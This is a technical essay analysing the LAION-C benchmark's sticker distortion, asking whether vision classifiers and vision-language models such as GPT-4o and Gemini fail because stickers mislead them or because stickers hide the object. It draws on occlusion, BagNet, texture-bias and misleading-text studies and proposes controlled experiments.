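In a caption under a set of GPT-4o's answers in the LAION-C appendix, Li and colleagues write that when GPT-4o gets a sticker image wrong, the contents of the stickers have typically misled it. They say it completely ignores the underlying image and fails to perceive its global structure, and that Gemini does the same. They don't report how many errors they inspected or how many wrong answers matched a sticker. The two models had accuracies of 36.5% and 38.1% on 8,000 sticker images each, so the researchers had about 10,000 errors they could have counted.

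The appendix shows 14 examples, seven for each model, with the model's answer and explanation. Only one is marked as a sticker image, a tool under 200 stickers. Gemini labelled it correctly, and its explanation mentions pliers in the centre. Twelve examples are errors on other distortions. The last is a picture of fruit that GPT-4o labelled a butterfly, with the explanation that many of the small images showed butterflies. The appendix doesn't identify the distortion in that picture, which could be Stickers or Mosaic. The paper therefore contains at most one example of the sticker error that the caption describes.

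The appendix marks four of the errors as Mosaic. Mosaic images are large pictures made up of small ones, and the models' explanations for these errors refer to the large picture. Gemini called a fish a dog because of its "general shape", and a chair a fruit because of its red and green colours. GPT-4o called a fish and a snake primates, citing the overall shape both times. All four images come from the two lowest levels, where the tiles were probably too small to recognise. Still, if the explanations are accurate, the models made these errors by misreading the large picture rather than by following the tiles.

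There are good reasons to doubt the explanations. The scoring instructions allowed only a one-word reply, so the explanations seem to come from a separate request, which the paper doesn't describe. If a model wrote its reasons after its label, the reasons depended on that label, and a model that has just answered "butterfly" is likely to produce reasons that suit a butterfly. Some explanations also mention things that are not in the picture. For example, GPT-4o's explanations mention visible scales on one chair and a hammer-like handle on another. Li and colleagues describe such statements as hallucinations. A model that makes these errors may be just as wrong about which part of the image led to its answer.

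Looking at the images doesn't solve the problem, because the stickers show so many things that a wrong answer will often match one of them by luck. At level 2, between 40 and 57 of the 200 stickers should come from photographs of the 16 superclasses. If each superclass supplies about the same number, that makes 2.5 to 3.6 stickers per superclass. The probability that a given superclass has at least one sticker is then:

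1 − e^(−2.5) = 92% to 1 − e^(−3.6) = 97%

A random guess would match one of the 51 or so stickers that remain whole about 47% to 60% of the time, and would nearly always match a sticker if fragments counted too.

The claim could still be true, since Li and colleagues presumably looked at many more images than they printed and may have seen a pattern much stronger than chance. But without a count, the claim is best treated as an informed observation.

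### The hypothesis about scene background

In the appendix, Li and colleagues try to explain why certain vision transformers beat people on images with stickers. They think these models probably use the background that remains visible, such as the water around a fish, and point out that some models still classify the image correctly at the higher levels, where almost nothing of the object is left. They also suggest that masked image modelling may have prepared these models for the task, since it trains a network on images with large parts missing.

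The researchers didn't test this, for example by removing the scene and measuring how much accuracy fell. They leave the question of which visual cues the models use for future work. The pixel counts make the idea plausible. In the earlier example of a fish that fills a quarter of the picture, about 27 pixels of the fish should remain at level 5, compared with 81 of the water. The water pixels are scattered, so they could show that much of the picture was blue, but not that it contained waves.

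Other experiments show that classifiers can sometimes identify an object after it has been removed from the picture. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), researchers outlined the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and removed it. A standard convolutional network still named the correct category for 13.3% of the photographs when they filled the space with grey, and for 26.4% when they blurred the bird instead. Some of this success may have come from the scene, but a bird-shaped grey patch also reveals the bird's outline. When a program filled the hole with invented scenery, the network recognised fewer of the birds. The result therefore depends on what replaces the object, which also complicates any comparison between stickers and other coverings.

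Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, found that vision-language models use the scene too. They erased an object from a photograph, filled the hole to match the surroundings and left the things that usually accompany the object. They asked each model whether the object was there. To allow for models that tend to answer "yes" to everything, they subtracted each model's error rate for an unrelated object, also absent from the edited image, from its error rate for the erased object. Models with larger differences also tended to report more objects that weren't there in unedited photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 18 models.

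The sticker claim and the background hypothesis are compatible because they concern different models and different outcomes. Li and colleagues use the stickers to explain the errors of two vision-language models, and the background to explain why some classifiers answer correctly. A single process could produce both outcomes. If a model uses evidence from every visible region, regardless of what the region belongs to, some visible water will help it answer "fish" and some visible fur will push it towards "dog". The answer then depends on which evidence is stronger in that image.

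Models that use the scene more are not necessarily easier to mislead with pasted content. Mohammad and Younis compared how much 18 models relied on the scene with how much they relied on a pasted sentence saying that a visible object was absent. The rank correlation was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.76 to 0.20), so the two tendencies may well be unrelated.

### Covering the object with shapes instead of pictures

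LAION-C offers a rough way to separate the effect of covering the object from the effect of misleading content. Its Geometric Shapes distortion covers the photograph with squares, circles, stars and similar figures, 150 of them at level 1 and 1,000 at level 5. According to Li and colleagues, the shapes hide 61.9% of the object at level 1 and 93.2% at level 5, compared with 65.8% and 91.6% for stickers. Averaged over the five levels, shapes hide 80.6% and stickers 81.9%. Observers should therefore score about the same on both distortions if covering is the only problem, and lower on stickers if the pictures on the stickers also mislead them.

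| Observer | Geometric Shapes (%) | Stickers (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H | 64.4 | 24.6 | 39.8 |
| EVA02-L | 76.4 | 40.6 | 35.8 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 52.2 | 20.8 | 31.4 |
| EVA-G | 81.0 | 53.4 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.9 | 38.1 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 36.5 | 17.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 14.2 |
| Average human | 34.3 | 29.1 | 5.2 |
| BEiT-v2-L | 11.8 | 43.8 | −32.0 |

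Sixteen of the 18 models scored lower on stickers, often by 20 points or more, while the average student lost only 5. This would fit with the pictures on the stickers misleading models much more than people. But GPT-4o and Gemini, supposedly the clearest cases of following stickers, lost less than most of the other strong models.

The two versions of BEiT-v2 don't fit the pattern: the larger scored 32 points higher on stickers than on shapes, and the smaller 23 points higher. If shapes only cover the object, while stickers both cover it and mislead, no model should score lower on shapes than on stickers. Either the shapes harm some networks in another way, perhaps through their strong edges or unusual colours, or some of the scores are wrong. Wrong scores are a serious possibility because the level-by-level figures for ViT-H conflict with its summary scores and show the same reversal. If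 those figures are right, the largest difference in the table changes sign.

Shapes can also mislead. A circle can suggest a ball, and GPT-4o labelled one ball with shapes pasted over it as a bottle. Its explanation described the outline of a bottle with a neck and body.

The two distortions also may not remove the same amount of information. After Li and colleagues trained ViT-H on all the distortions, it scored 73.7% on shapes at level 5 but only 14.3% on stickers. The training rewarded the model for ignoring the stickers, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from missing information. This fits the earlier calculation that 1,200 stickers leave almost none of the photograph visible. Models may therefore have higher summary scores on shapes partly because shapes leave more of the photograph visible.

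At levels 1 and 2, the trained model scored above 96% on both distortions, so both left enough evidence for a correct answer. Those levels would be the best place to compare the effects of content. But among untrained models, Li and colleagues give numerical scores by level only for ViT-H, and those scores are disputed. At level 1, ViT-H scored 30.9% on shapes and 97.3% on stickers, the opposite of what we would expect if the stickers were misleading the model. Comparing shapes with stickers gives some support to the idea that content matters, but far less than the summary scores seem to at first.

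### Blank squares

Blank squares give a cleaner measure of the effect of covering. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues used them to test early vision transformers in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021). They divided each ImageNet validation photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, the same size as a LAION-C sticker, and turned a random selection black. The models then had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

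With half the squares black, a small transformer called DeiT-S still classified 70% of the photographs correctly. ResNet-50, which has about the same number of learned weights, scored 0.1%, no better than guessing. With 90% of the squares black, the larger DeiT-B scored 37%. ViT-H, a much bigger network, scored 28.7% at sticker level 3, where stickers cover about 87% of the image, even though it had only 16 options to choose from. That score comes from the higher of its two conflicting sets of scores.

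It is tempting to attribute that gap to what the stickers show, but the squares also differ in where they lie. Naseer and colleagues blacked out exactly the squares that the transformers used as tokens, so every remaining token was completely clean. Stickers land anywhere and can spoil up to four tokens each. If edge effects are ignored, a sticker overlaps a given token of 16 by 16 pixels in 31 × 31 = 961 of 50,176 possible positions, so the share of tokens that *N* stickers leave untouched is:

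clean tokens = (1 − 961/50,176)^*N*

With 100 stickers, about 28 of the 196 tokens (14%) stay clean. Blacking out the same 40% of the image along the grid would leave 118 clean tokens. With 200 stickers, about 4 tokens stay clean, compared with 71 for grid-aligned black squares covering the same area. Stickers can therefore harm a transformer much more than aligned black squares, even if the stickers' contents have no effect.

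ResNet-50 failed completely when black squares covered half the image, even though the squares showed no other object. Covering alone could make it fail, so its score of 7.0% on stickers is no evidence that the stickers misled it. The LAION-C version had a newer training recipe and may cope better with black squares, but nobody seems to have tested both versions on both stickers and black squares.

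Naseer and colleagues also used another network to judge how much each square contributed to the main object, and removed squares on that basis. The transformers did better than convolutional networks whether the missing squares came mostly from the object or mostly from its surroundings. The transformers may have used the scene when the object was missing, but they could also have used whatever parts of the object remained.

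### Transplanted objects and shuffled patches

To isolate the effect of misleading content, an experimenter has to change what a pasted piece shows without hiding more of the original object. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, came close to this with object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. They cut an object out of one photograph along its outline, pasted it into another and moved it across the picture in small steps. An elephant in a living room sometimes went undetected, and in one position the detector called it a chair. Other objects changed labels or disappeared from the results, including some that the elephant didn't touch.

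The researchers measured the effect in 29 images. They counted a position of the pasted object as affected when the boxes for the original objects, matched by class, overlapped their earlier locations by less than half on average. This happened in 20.6% of positions, but in only 4.5% when they excluded every position where the pasted object overlapped an original one. Most of the disruption thus occurred when the pasted object covered some of an original one, but it could also change the results without hiding anything.

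In one of their examples, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. When the researchers blacked out everything outside the box around the cat, the label stayed the same. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, it changed to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, it changed to "dog". The visible part of the cat was identical in all four versions, so the changes must have come from the pixels around it. But this is a single picture and an old detector. Detectors, unlike ordinary classifiers, also remove overlapping boxes, and this step may account for some of the effects on distant objects.

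*Patch Shortcuts* (2021) describes a control closer to the one needed for stickers. The researchers looked for small patches that changed a classifier's answer from "no car" to "car" when pasted into another image. Pasting also creates artificial edges, which might have caused the change. To check, they replaced each patch with its average colour or shuffled its contents, then pasted it as before. The number of changed answers dropped sharply, even below the number for intact, randomly chosen patches. The classifier must therefore have responded to the content of the patches, not just the edges.

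### Misleading words beside a visible object

Vision-language models can also read, so a written word can mislead them. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes in which an object stands beside a paper note with the handwritten name of something else. A clock, for example, might have a note that reads "taxi". They also made a copy of each photograph with the writing painted over in the colour of the note. The object is equally visible in both versions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the word.

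The models had to choose between the object and the word. The table shows some of the results, including those for the version of GPT-4o that Li and colleagues tested on stickers. Both LLaVA models use the CLIP network in the first row as their image network.

| Model | Word painted over (%) | Word visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L, 336 pixels) | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion weights | 97.5 | 58.4 |
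| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion weights | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

The CLIP score of 33.9% is below the 50% expected from guessing. Missing information can lower accuracy to chance, but it can't make a model choose one particular wrong answer two times out of three, so the score is direct evidence of misleading content. LAION-C can't provide such clear evidence because its stickers come from many classes and don't all favour the same wrong answer.

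GPT-4o lost less than 3 points, so misleading content had almost no effect on the model when the object was in plain view. If the stickers did mislead GPT-4o in LAION-C, it may be because they also hid most of the object. Both effects would then matter, because a false cue would decide the answer only when evidence of the real object was weak. The comparison is limited, however, because a word is very different from a scrap of fur, and choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among 16.

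The LLaVA results also suggest that how easily a model is misled doesn't depend only on its image network. Both LLaVA models use the same image network, but the one with the larger language model lost 14 points and the one with the smaller lost 39. The larger model may be better at distinguishing what a note says from what the object is. A vision-language model might similarly recognise that an image has stickers on it and discount them, whereas an ordinary classifier has no separate stage for this.

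Mohammad and Younis turned this kind of comparison into a measure of how easily a cue misleads a model. They pasted a label with a word on it onto each of 100 photographs and asked whether an absent object was there. In one version the label named the absent object, and in the control it named an object that really was in the picture. Their measure is:

reliance = (share of "yes" answers, label names the absent object) − (share of "yes" answers, label names the present object)

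Both versions have the same kind of label, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of adding any label. The researchers then used the measure to predict which models would most often report an absent object because of the handwritten notes in the photographs by Westerhoff and colleagues. The rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.76 across 30 models. For nine models not used to develop the method, it was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.58 to 1.00). The researchers had fixed their predictions in advance.

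The same method would work for picture stickers, but the published values can't replace that measurement. When Mohammad and Younis measured reliance with sentences saying an object was absent, it had a correlation of −0.50 with the effect of the handwritten notes. Models that relied more on these sentences were, if anything, less likely to accept a false name. How much a model relied on labels when answering yes or no also didn't predict how much it relied on them when naming an object freely, with a correlation of −0.02. GPT-4o's good result with handwritten words is therefore little evidence of how it handles picture stickers when it has to pick one of 16 categories.

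Newer vision-language models are still misled by other kinds of images. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *MVI-Bench*, tested 18 models on 624 pairs of similar pictures, one ordinary and one with a misleading feature such as a mirror or an optical illusion. GPT-5-Chat's accuracy fell from 90% to 61% on illusions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 86.5% to 54.8% on mirrors. All six closed models lost more than a fifth of their accuracy overall. The researchers had dropped many of the pairs that were easy for two small models, which probably made the losses larger. None of the pictures has a layer of stickers, so the results don't show how much misleading content matters in sticker images.

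### A test that would decide the matter

Researchers often study damaged images and misleading content separately. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), for instance, describes one test with distracting content and another with 20 ordinary corruptions. Stickers combine both problems, so an experiment to separate their effects has to cover the same parts of the image each time and change only what the stickers show.

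For each photograph, the researchers would choose a set of random positions once and fill the same squares in four ways:

| Filling | What it adds to the covering |
|---|---|
| Plain grey | Edges, but no picture |
| Scrambled stickers, with their pixels shuffled | Edges, colours and clutter |
| Stickers from other photographs of the correct class | Evidence for the right answer |
| Stickers from a single wrong class | Evidence for one wrong answer |

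All four versions leave the same part of the photograph visible. The fall in accuracy from the clean photograph to the grey version measures the effect of covering, although the grey squares may also disturb some networks because they are unfamiliar. The further fall from grey to scrambled stickers measures the effect of clutter, and the fall from scrambled to wrong-class stickers measures the effect of misleading content. If a model scores about the same with all four fillings, it lacks information about the object and doesn't follow the stickers. If it scores much higher with correct-class stickers and much lower with wrong-class ones, it is using their content. Accuracy well below 6.25% with wrong-class stickers would show this as clearly as CLIP's result with the handwritten notes.

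Accuracy doesn't show which wrong answers a model gives, so the researchers would also count how often the answer names the class on the stickers. They would need to compare that number with the rate expected by chance, which isn't simply 1 in 16, because a model may fall back on a favourite answer when an image is unclear. Three of GPT-4o's seven published errors are "primate", for example. The scrambled stickers provide a better baseline:

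excess matches = (share of answers naming the sticker class, intact stickers) − (share naming the same class, scrambled stickers)

Suppose a model answers "dog" for 300 of 1,000 photographs without dogs when they are covered with dog stickers, and for 120 when the same stickers are scrambled, a difference of 18 percentage points. Using the chance rate of 1 in 16 as the baseline would have given almost 24 points, because part of the model's general preference for "dog" would have been counted as an effect of the stickers. Each class should serve as the wrong class equally often, so that one distinctive texture doesn't dominate the result.

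A weaker version of this test could use the original LAION-C images, with their mixture of stickers, if someone recreated them and recorded every sticker. For each wrong answer, the researchers would measure the share of the visible sticker area that shows the class the model named, then measure the share showing that class on other images at the same level. If GPT-4o typically follows the stickers, the share should be much higher on the image it was classifying than on the others.

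The test would need several levels, because misleading content may matter little while the object is still easy to recognise. At the highest level, the object has nearly vanished, so almost any evidence could determine the answer. Levels 2 and 3 are probably the most informative, because the trained ViT-H's results showed that these images contain usable evidence that the untrained model often missed. The test should also use both cropped stickers and shrunken photographs, to find out whether fragments are enough to mislead a model or whether a complete small object is needed.

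Two variations would test the rest of Li and colleagues' proposals. First, the researchers could keep the stickers from an image a model got wrong and replace the photograph beneath them. If the model ignores the photograph completely when it makes a sticker error, it should usually give the same wrong answer again. Second, to test the background hypothesis, they could place the same number of grey squares only on the object or only on its surroundings, in photographs where each fills about half the picture. If EVA-G beats people by using the scene, covering the surroundings should lower its accuracy far more than theirs.

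## How local patches add up to a wrong answer

A model that only adds up the evidence from every visible region could predict the class shown on the stickers without treating any sticker as the main object. This is the simplest mechanism that would produce sticker errors, and one family of networks works exactly this way.

### A network that only adds up patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) designed the BagNets to make decisions that are easier to explain than an ordinary network's. The name comes from "bag of words", an old way of classifying a document by counting its words and ignoring their order. Brendel and Bethge took a ResNet-50 and shrank most of its 3 × 3 filters to 1 × 1, so that each value in the last layer depends on only a small square of the image.

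For each patch, a BagNet computes 2,048 features and turns them into points for every class. It then averages the points over all positions:

score of class *c* = (1/*P*) × Σ over patches *p* of *w(c)* · *f(p)*

Here *P* is the number of positions, *f(p)* is the list of features for patch *p*, and *w(c)* is a list of learned weights for class *c*. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. To get probabilities, the network raises *e* to each class score and divides each result by their sum. Each patch adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the rest of the picture shows. As Brendel and Bethge put it, five unconnected wheels alone would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

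In the table below, the BagNets' first-answer accuracies come from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. The other figures, including both for ResNet-50, come from Geirhos and colleagues. All the figures are for clean photographs and all 1,000 categories.

| Network | First answer correct (%) | Correct answer among the top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
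| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55.1 | 80.3 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3 | 86.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 92.9 |

The middle BagNet uses patches one pixel wider than a sticker and still gets more than half the photographs right. It averages over many overlapping patches of each picture, so a single patch may not identify the object that often. Some of the evidence comes from outside the object. The BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often hold up their catch for photographs.

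### How far ordinary networks resemble a BagNet

The BagNet scores show that small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs. Brendel and Bethge also ran several comparisons to find out whether ordinary networks use that information in the same way.

In one experiment, researchers scrambled photographs with software that keeps the local features but destroys the layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. The software doesn't work with ResNets, so they couldn't repeat the test on those networks.

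The researchers also tested directly whether the effects of local patches add up. They replaced a set of separated squares in an image with their average colour, first one square at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect if the squares are far enough apart. In VGG-16, they nearly added up when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. In deeper networks, the sum was further from the joint effect.

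They also masked the 100 small squares that a BagNet ranked as most important, which covered at most 13% of the image. The average probability of the leading class dropped to 0.15–0.19 in VGG-16, 0.26–0.29 in ResNet-50, and 0.37–0.39 in the deeper ResNet-152. All three networks depended on many of the same parts of the image as the BagNets, but the probability stayed higher in the deeper ones when those parts were masked.

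VGG-16 is therefore close to a BagNet, and ResNet-50 is less like one. BagNets also score near chance on the anagram pairs, which some newer models handle well. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings and trained networks on the result, ResNet-50 had the correct answer among its top five for 79.0% of the repainted test images, compared with 48.9% for the 33-pixel BagNet and 10.0% for the 9-pixel one. So ResNet-50 can learn to combine evidence over longer distances when small patches are no longer enough to identify the object.

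### A worked example

This example uses a BagNet's arithmetic with invented numbers. A picture of a fish is divided into 100 equal regions. A region showing part of a fish gives 6 points to "fish" and none to the other 15 superclasses. A region showing part of a dog does the same for "dog", and a blank region gives no points. The network averages the points over the 100 regions and converts the averages into probabilities.

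| Visible fish regions | What covers the rest | Fish (%) | Strongest wrong class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nothing | 96.4 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 80 blank squares | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 80 stickers, 5 from each superclass | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 96 stickers: 5 fish, 11 dog, the rest spread evenly | 7.3 | 8.3 (dog) |
| 20 | 80 dog stickers | 2.4 | 87.5 (dog) |

The second and third rows are identical because five stickers from each superclass raise every score by the same 0.3, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The misleading content cancels out, so an even mixture of stickers does exactly as much harm as blank squares, all of it by covering the fish.

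Random sampling usually spreads stickers unevenly across classes. With 96 stickers, each of the 16 superclasses gets six on average, but one can easily get 11. This doesn't change the answer while 20 regions of fish are visible, but when only four are left, the wrong class with the most stickers can outweigh the fish, as in the fourth row.

With 80 dog stickers nothing cancels, because all the false votes go to the same class. It wouldn't even take 80: if the other squares were blank, 21 dog stickers would outvote 20 regions of fish. In general, a wrong class *k* beats "fish" when:

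*n(k)* × *s(k)* > *n*(fish) × *s*(fish)

where *n* is the number of regions that support a class, including stickers, and *s* is the average number of points each one gives. A class can therefore win with few stickers if its surface is distinctive. A piece of butterfly wing may be worth several pieces of plain bottle.

The network gets both the fourth and fifth rows wrong, but it gives "dog" 8.3% in one and 87.5% in the other. If real classifiers work this way, they should make low-confidence errors on LAION-C's mixed stickers and high-confidence errors on stickers from a single class. Researchers could check this from the probabilities classifiers already produce.

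The example makes one generous assumption, that each region shows either fish or sticker. Real patches often contain some of both. If edge effects are ignored, the share of patches *q* pixels wide that *N* stickers leave untouched is:

clean patches = (1 − (*q* + 15)²/50,176)^*N*

At level 1, with 100 stickers, this gives 32% for 9-pixel patches, 13% for 17-pixel patches and 0.9% for 33-pixel patches. A larger patch contains more information about the fish, but a sticker almost always spoils it. This may help explain why ResNet-50, which combines information over larger areas, averaged only 7.0% on sticker images. It also suggests the 9-pixel BagNet might lose a smaller share of its accuracy to stickers than the 33-pixel one, but Li and colleagues list no sticker score for any BagNet.

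### Why a random mixture should favour dogs

The stickers in LAION-C are chosen at random from ImageNet's validation set, which contains many photographs of dogs. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that ImageNet has over a hundred categories for dog breeds. The validation set has 50 photographs of each category, so if every photograph were equally likely to be chosen, more than 10% of all stickers would come from photographs of dogs.

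At level 2, dogs would supply more than 20 of the 200 stickers, while a superclass with ten ImageNet categories would supply about two. No superclass can have fewer than ten, because the LAION-C team started with 500 validation photographs for each. If a network simply adds up local evidence, its errors should lean towards superclasses with many ImageNet categories, such as "dog".

Whether this skew affects the results depends on how researchers combine the categories. Suppose "dog" has 100 categories and "fish" has ten, and a network that cannot tell the categories apart gives every ImageNet category the same 0.1%. Adding up the probabilities gives 10% for "dog" and 1% for "fish", so "dog" wins. Averaging them, as Li and colleagues did, removes this advantage because both get 0.1%.

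Averaging can also overcorrect. If the network puts 20% on a single breed of dog, that adds only 0.2 points to the average for "dog", while the same 20% on a single kind of fish adds 2 points to the average for "fish". When a classifier's probabilities are concentrated on a few categories, averaging therefore pushes its errors towards small superclasses. So the additive account predicts an excess of "dog" answers under summing, and little excess or even a shortage under averaging. Anyone with the classifiers' original outputs could check this by scoring them both ways. Li and colleagues credit the averaging method to the 2018 paper on generalisation, but that paper's main text describes a sum.

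GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro reply with one word, so this correction doesn't apply to them. If they add up evidence from the stickers, they should answer "dog" too often. But an excess of "dog" answers wouldn't prove this, because networks also overuse certain answers when they can't recognise the image. In the 2018 experiments, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong random noise, and "dog" or "bird" for pictures distorted in another way. The number of training images per class didn't fully explain these biases. People spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 options.

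Researchers could separate the two causes by drawing equal numbers of stickers from every superclass. The excess of "dog" answers would disappear if the mix of stickers caused it, and remain if the model tends to answer "dog" regardless of the mix.

The order of the image files could also shift the mixture. *Back to Source* took its smaller pool of 5,000 images sequentially from the validation set. If the files were in random order, the pool would have about the usual share of dogs, but if they were sorted by category, it would cover only 100 of the 1,000 categories and the predicted skew would change completely.

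### The texture-bias experiment

An additive network could use any kind of local evidence, and researchers have argued since 2018 about which kind ordinary networks prefer. The argument matters here because a square 16 pixels wide can contain plenty of texture but not much shape.

Geirhos and colleagues made "cue-conflict" pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin, in which shape suggests one class and texture another. They defined a texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so many bottles side by side form a texture, but a single bottle doesn't. They made the pictures only from object photographs and texture images that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to choose among 16 icons.

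The shape share is the percentage of answers that matched the shape, among those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people but much lower for all four networks: 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture, and suggested that adding up many local texture features might be enough to solve ImageNet.

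Some of their texture images resemble a picture covered in stickers of one class. For man-made objects, the researchers often used photographs of many copies of the same thing, such as rows of bottles. All four networks named the repeated object, as the additive account predicts, but the researchers had kept only the images that the networks got right. The images therefore show that networks can respond this way, but not how often they do.

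The shape share also does not measure how often a network recognises anything. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that matches the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that matches them in 80% and 20%. They found that convolutional networks, when free to choose among all 1,000 categories, matched the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict pictures, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three quarters.

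### The reply: local shape

Burgert and colleagues object that the borrowed "texture" also includes colours and pieces of outline, so a network that follows it may be responding to those instead. They also distinguish preferring a cue from needing it. A network may follow texture in an artificial image where texture and shape conflict, because the texture is more conspicuous, and still depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs.

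In their own test, an older version of ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when smoothing removed texture, but only 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Accuracy fell more from shuffling than from smoothing in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls, which have distinctive surfaces.

The shuffling was the stronger treatment, however. By the researchers' measures, it left only 18% of the shape, while the smoothing left about half of the texture. This imbalance may explain part of the difference between 80% and 28%, although other methods of removing texture and shape gave similar patterns. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges, which could themselves confuse a network.

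Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ResNet-50 with a different method. They made separate pictures of pure shape and pure texture, so the cues did not compete within one image, and recorded how high the network ranked the correct category for each. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older cue-conflict images. They chose their 20 test classes because people could recognise them clearly by shape or by texture, so the balance may differ for other objects. They also criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine texture.

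*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) still uses the older test with cue-conflict images, and reports texture biases of 76% for VGG-16 and 55% for ResNet-50. Estimates for ResNet-50 thus range from about half to more than three quarters, depending on the images and the scoring, so its preference for texture looks less like a fixed property than it did in 2018.

### Which account fits a 16-pixel sticker

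The effect of shuffling depends on piece size, which gives a rough idea of how large a region ResNet-50 needs. In a 6 × 6 grid, the pieces are about 37 pixels wide. In a 3 × 3 grid, they are about 75 pixels wide, and the network kept 83% of its accuracy. Its most useful evidence seems to come from regions larger than 37 pixels but often no larger than 75. Unlike ResNet-50, the smaller BagNets would keep much of their evidence in the 6 × 6 version, because about two thirds of all 9-pixel patches and 38% of 17-pixel patches lie entirely within one piece.

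This explains how stickers affect the underlying image better than a pure texture account does. At level 1, 60% of the pixels are still visible, so a network that relied on texture should find plenty of fish scales in the gaps. But only about 0.4% of squares 37 pixels wide are free of stickers, so stickers cross nearly all the larger contours. ResNet-50's accuracy at that level was probably no higher than about 10%, as we would expect if it needed those contours.

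The match isn't perfect. The ResNet-50 in LAION-C was trained with a newer recipe. The recipe for Burgert and colleagues' modern version came from the same paper, and that version kept 62% of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle. The LAION-C network should therefore have depended less on larger contours than the older network did, but it failed on stickers. The sticker edges or the false evidence may have caused some of the errors.

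The local cues that would make a sticker misleading are less clear. A 37-pixel piece has more than five times the area of a sticker. If the older ResNet-50 struggled to recognise an object from shuffled pieces of that size, a 16-pixel crop of a dog can hardly supply much local shape. The crop would have to mislead the network mainly through colour, texture and short bits of contour, which fits the older texture account better. If each sticker is instead a shrunken photograph, it may contain a complete outline, and local shape could mislead the network.

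An experiment that altered only the stickers could settle whether the false evidence is mainly texture or shape. Researchers would smooth the surfaces inside each sticker in one version, and cut each sticker into tiny pieces and shuffle them in another. If smoothing made the model name the sticker's class much less often, the false evidence would be mainly texture, and if shuffling had the larger effect, it would be mainly shape. The experiments with BagNets, shuffling and cue conflict described here all used image classifiers, so they don't show whether vision-language models add up local evidence in the same way. The test should therefore include GPT-4o and Gemini.

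## How attention and training affect the use of the whole image

In a BagNet, a patch of dog fur adds the same amount to the "dog" score whatever surrounds it. In a vision transformer, attention lets the rest of the image change what each token contributes. But whether this happens depends on training, and two transformers of the same design can differ greatly in how much they use the rest of the image.

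### How attention could discount a sticker

To compare tokens, an attention layer computes two shorter lists of numbers from each token's vector, a query *q* and a key *k*. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is:

*a(i,j)* = exp(*q(i)* · *k(j)* / √*d*) ÷ Σ over *m* of exp(*q(i)* · *k(m)* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists. The weight is large when token *j*'s key fits token *i*'s query better than other keys do. The network learns how to compute queries and keys, so a good fit could mean a similar colour, a nearby position or membership of the same object.

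If a square of brown fur lies among squares of scales and water, the fur token's vector already includes some information about its surroundings after one layer of attention. Later layers can rewrite that vector so it no longer suggests a dog. They can also leave it unchanged but give it little weight when the extra token used for classification collects information from the others.

The earlier example of a fish with 20 visible regions shows how much this could help. Suppose 80 stickers, five from each superclass, cover the rest of the image, and the network weights each region by the number of other regions that suggest the same class. Each of the 25 fish regions (20 visible and five on stickers) has 24 matches, and every other region has four. Fish then gets 25 × 24 = 600 of the 900 units of weight, or 67%, compared with 25% if all regions counted equally.

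The same rule is harmful when the stickers all show the same class. With 80 dog stickers, the share for fish falls from 20% to about 6%. A network that favours mutually consistent evidence should therefore perform better on LAION-C's random mixture than on stickers from a single class.

### Do transformers know which tokens belong together?

To do better than this rule, a network needs to represent which tokens belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for that information in several trained transformers. They took the vectors of two tokens from one photograph, *x* and *y*, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to judge whether both came from the same object. The most accurate probe compares the vectors in much the same way as attention does:

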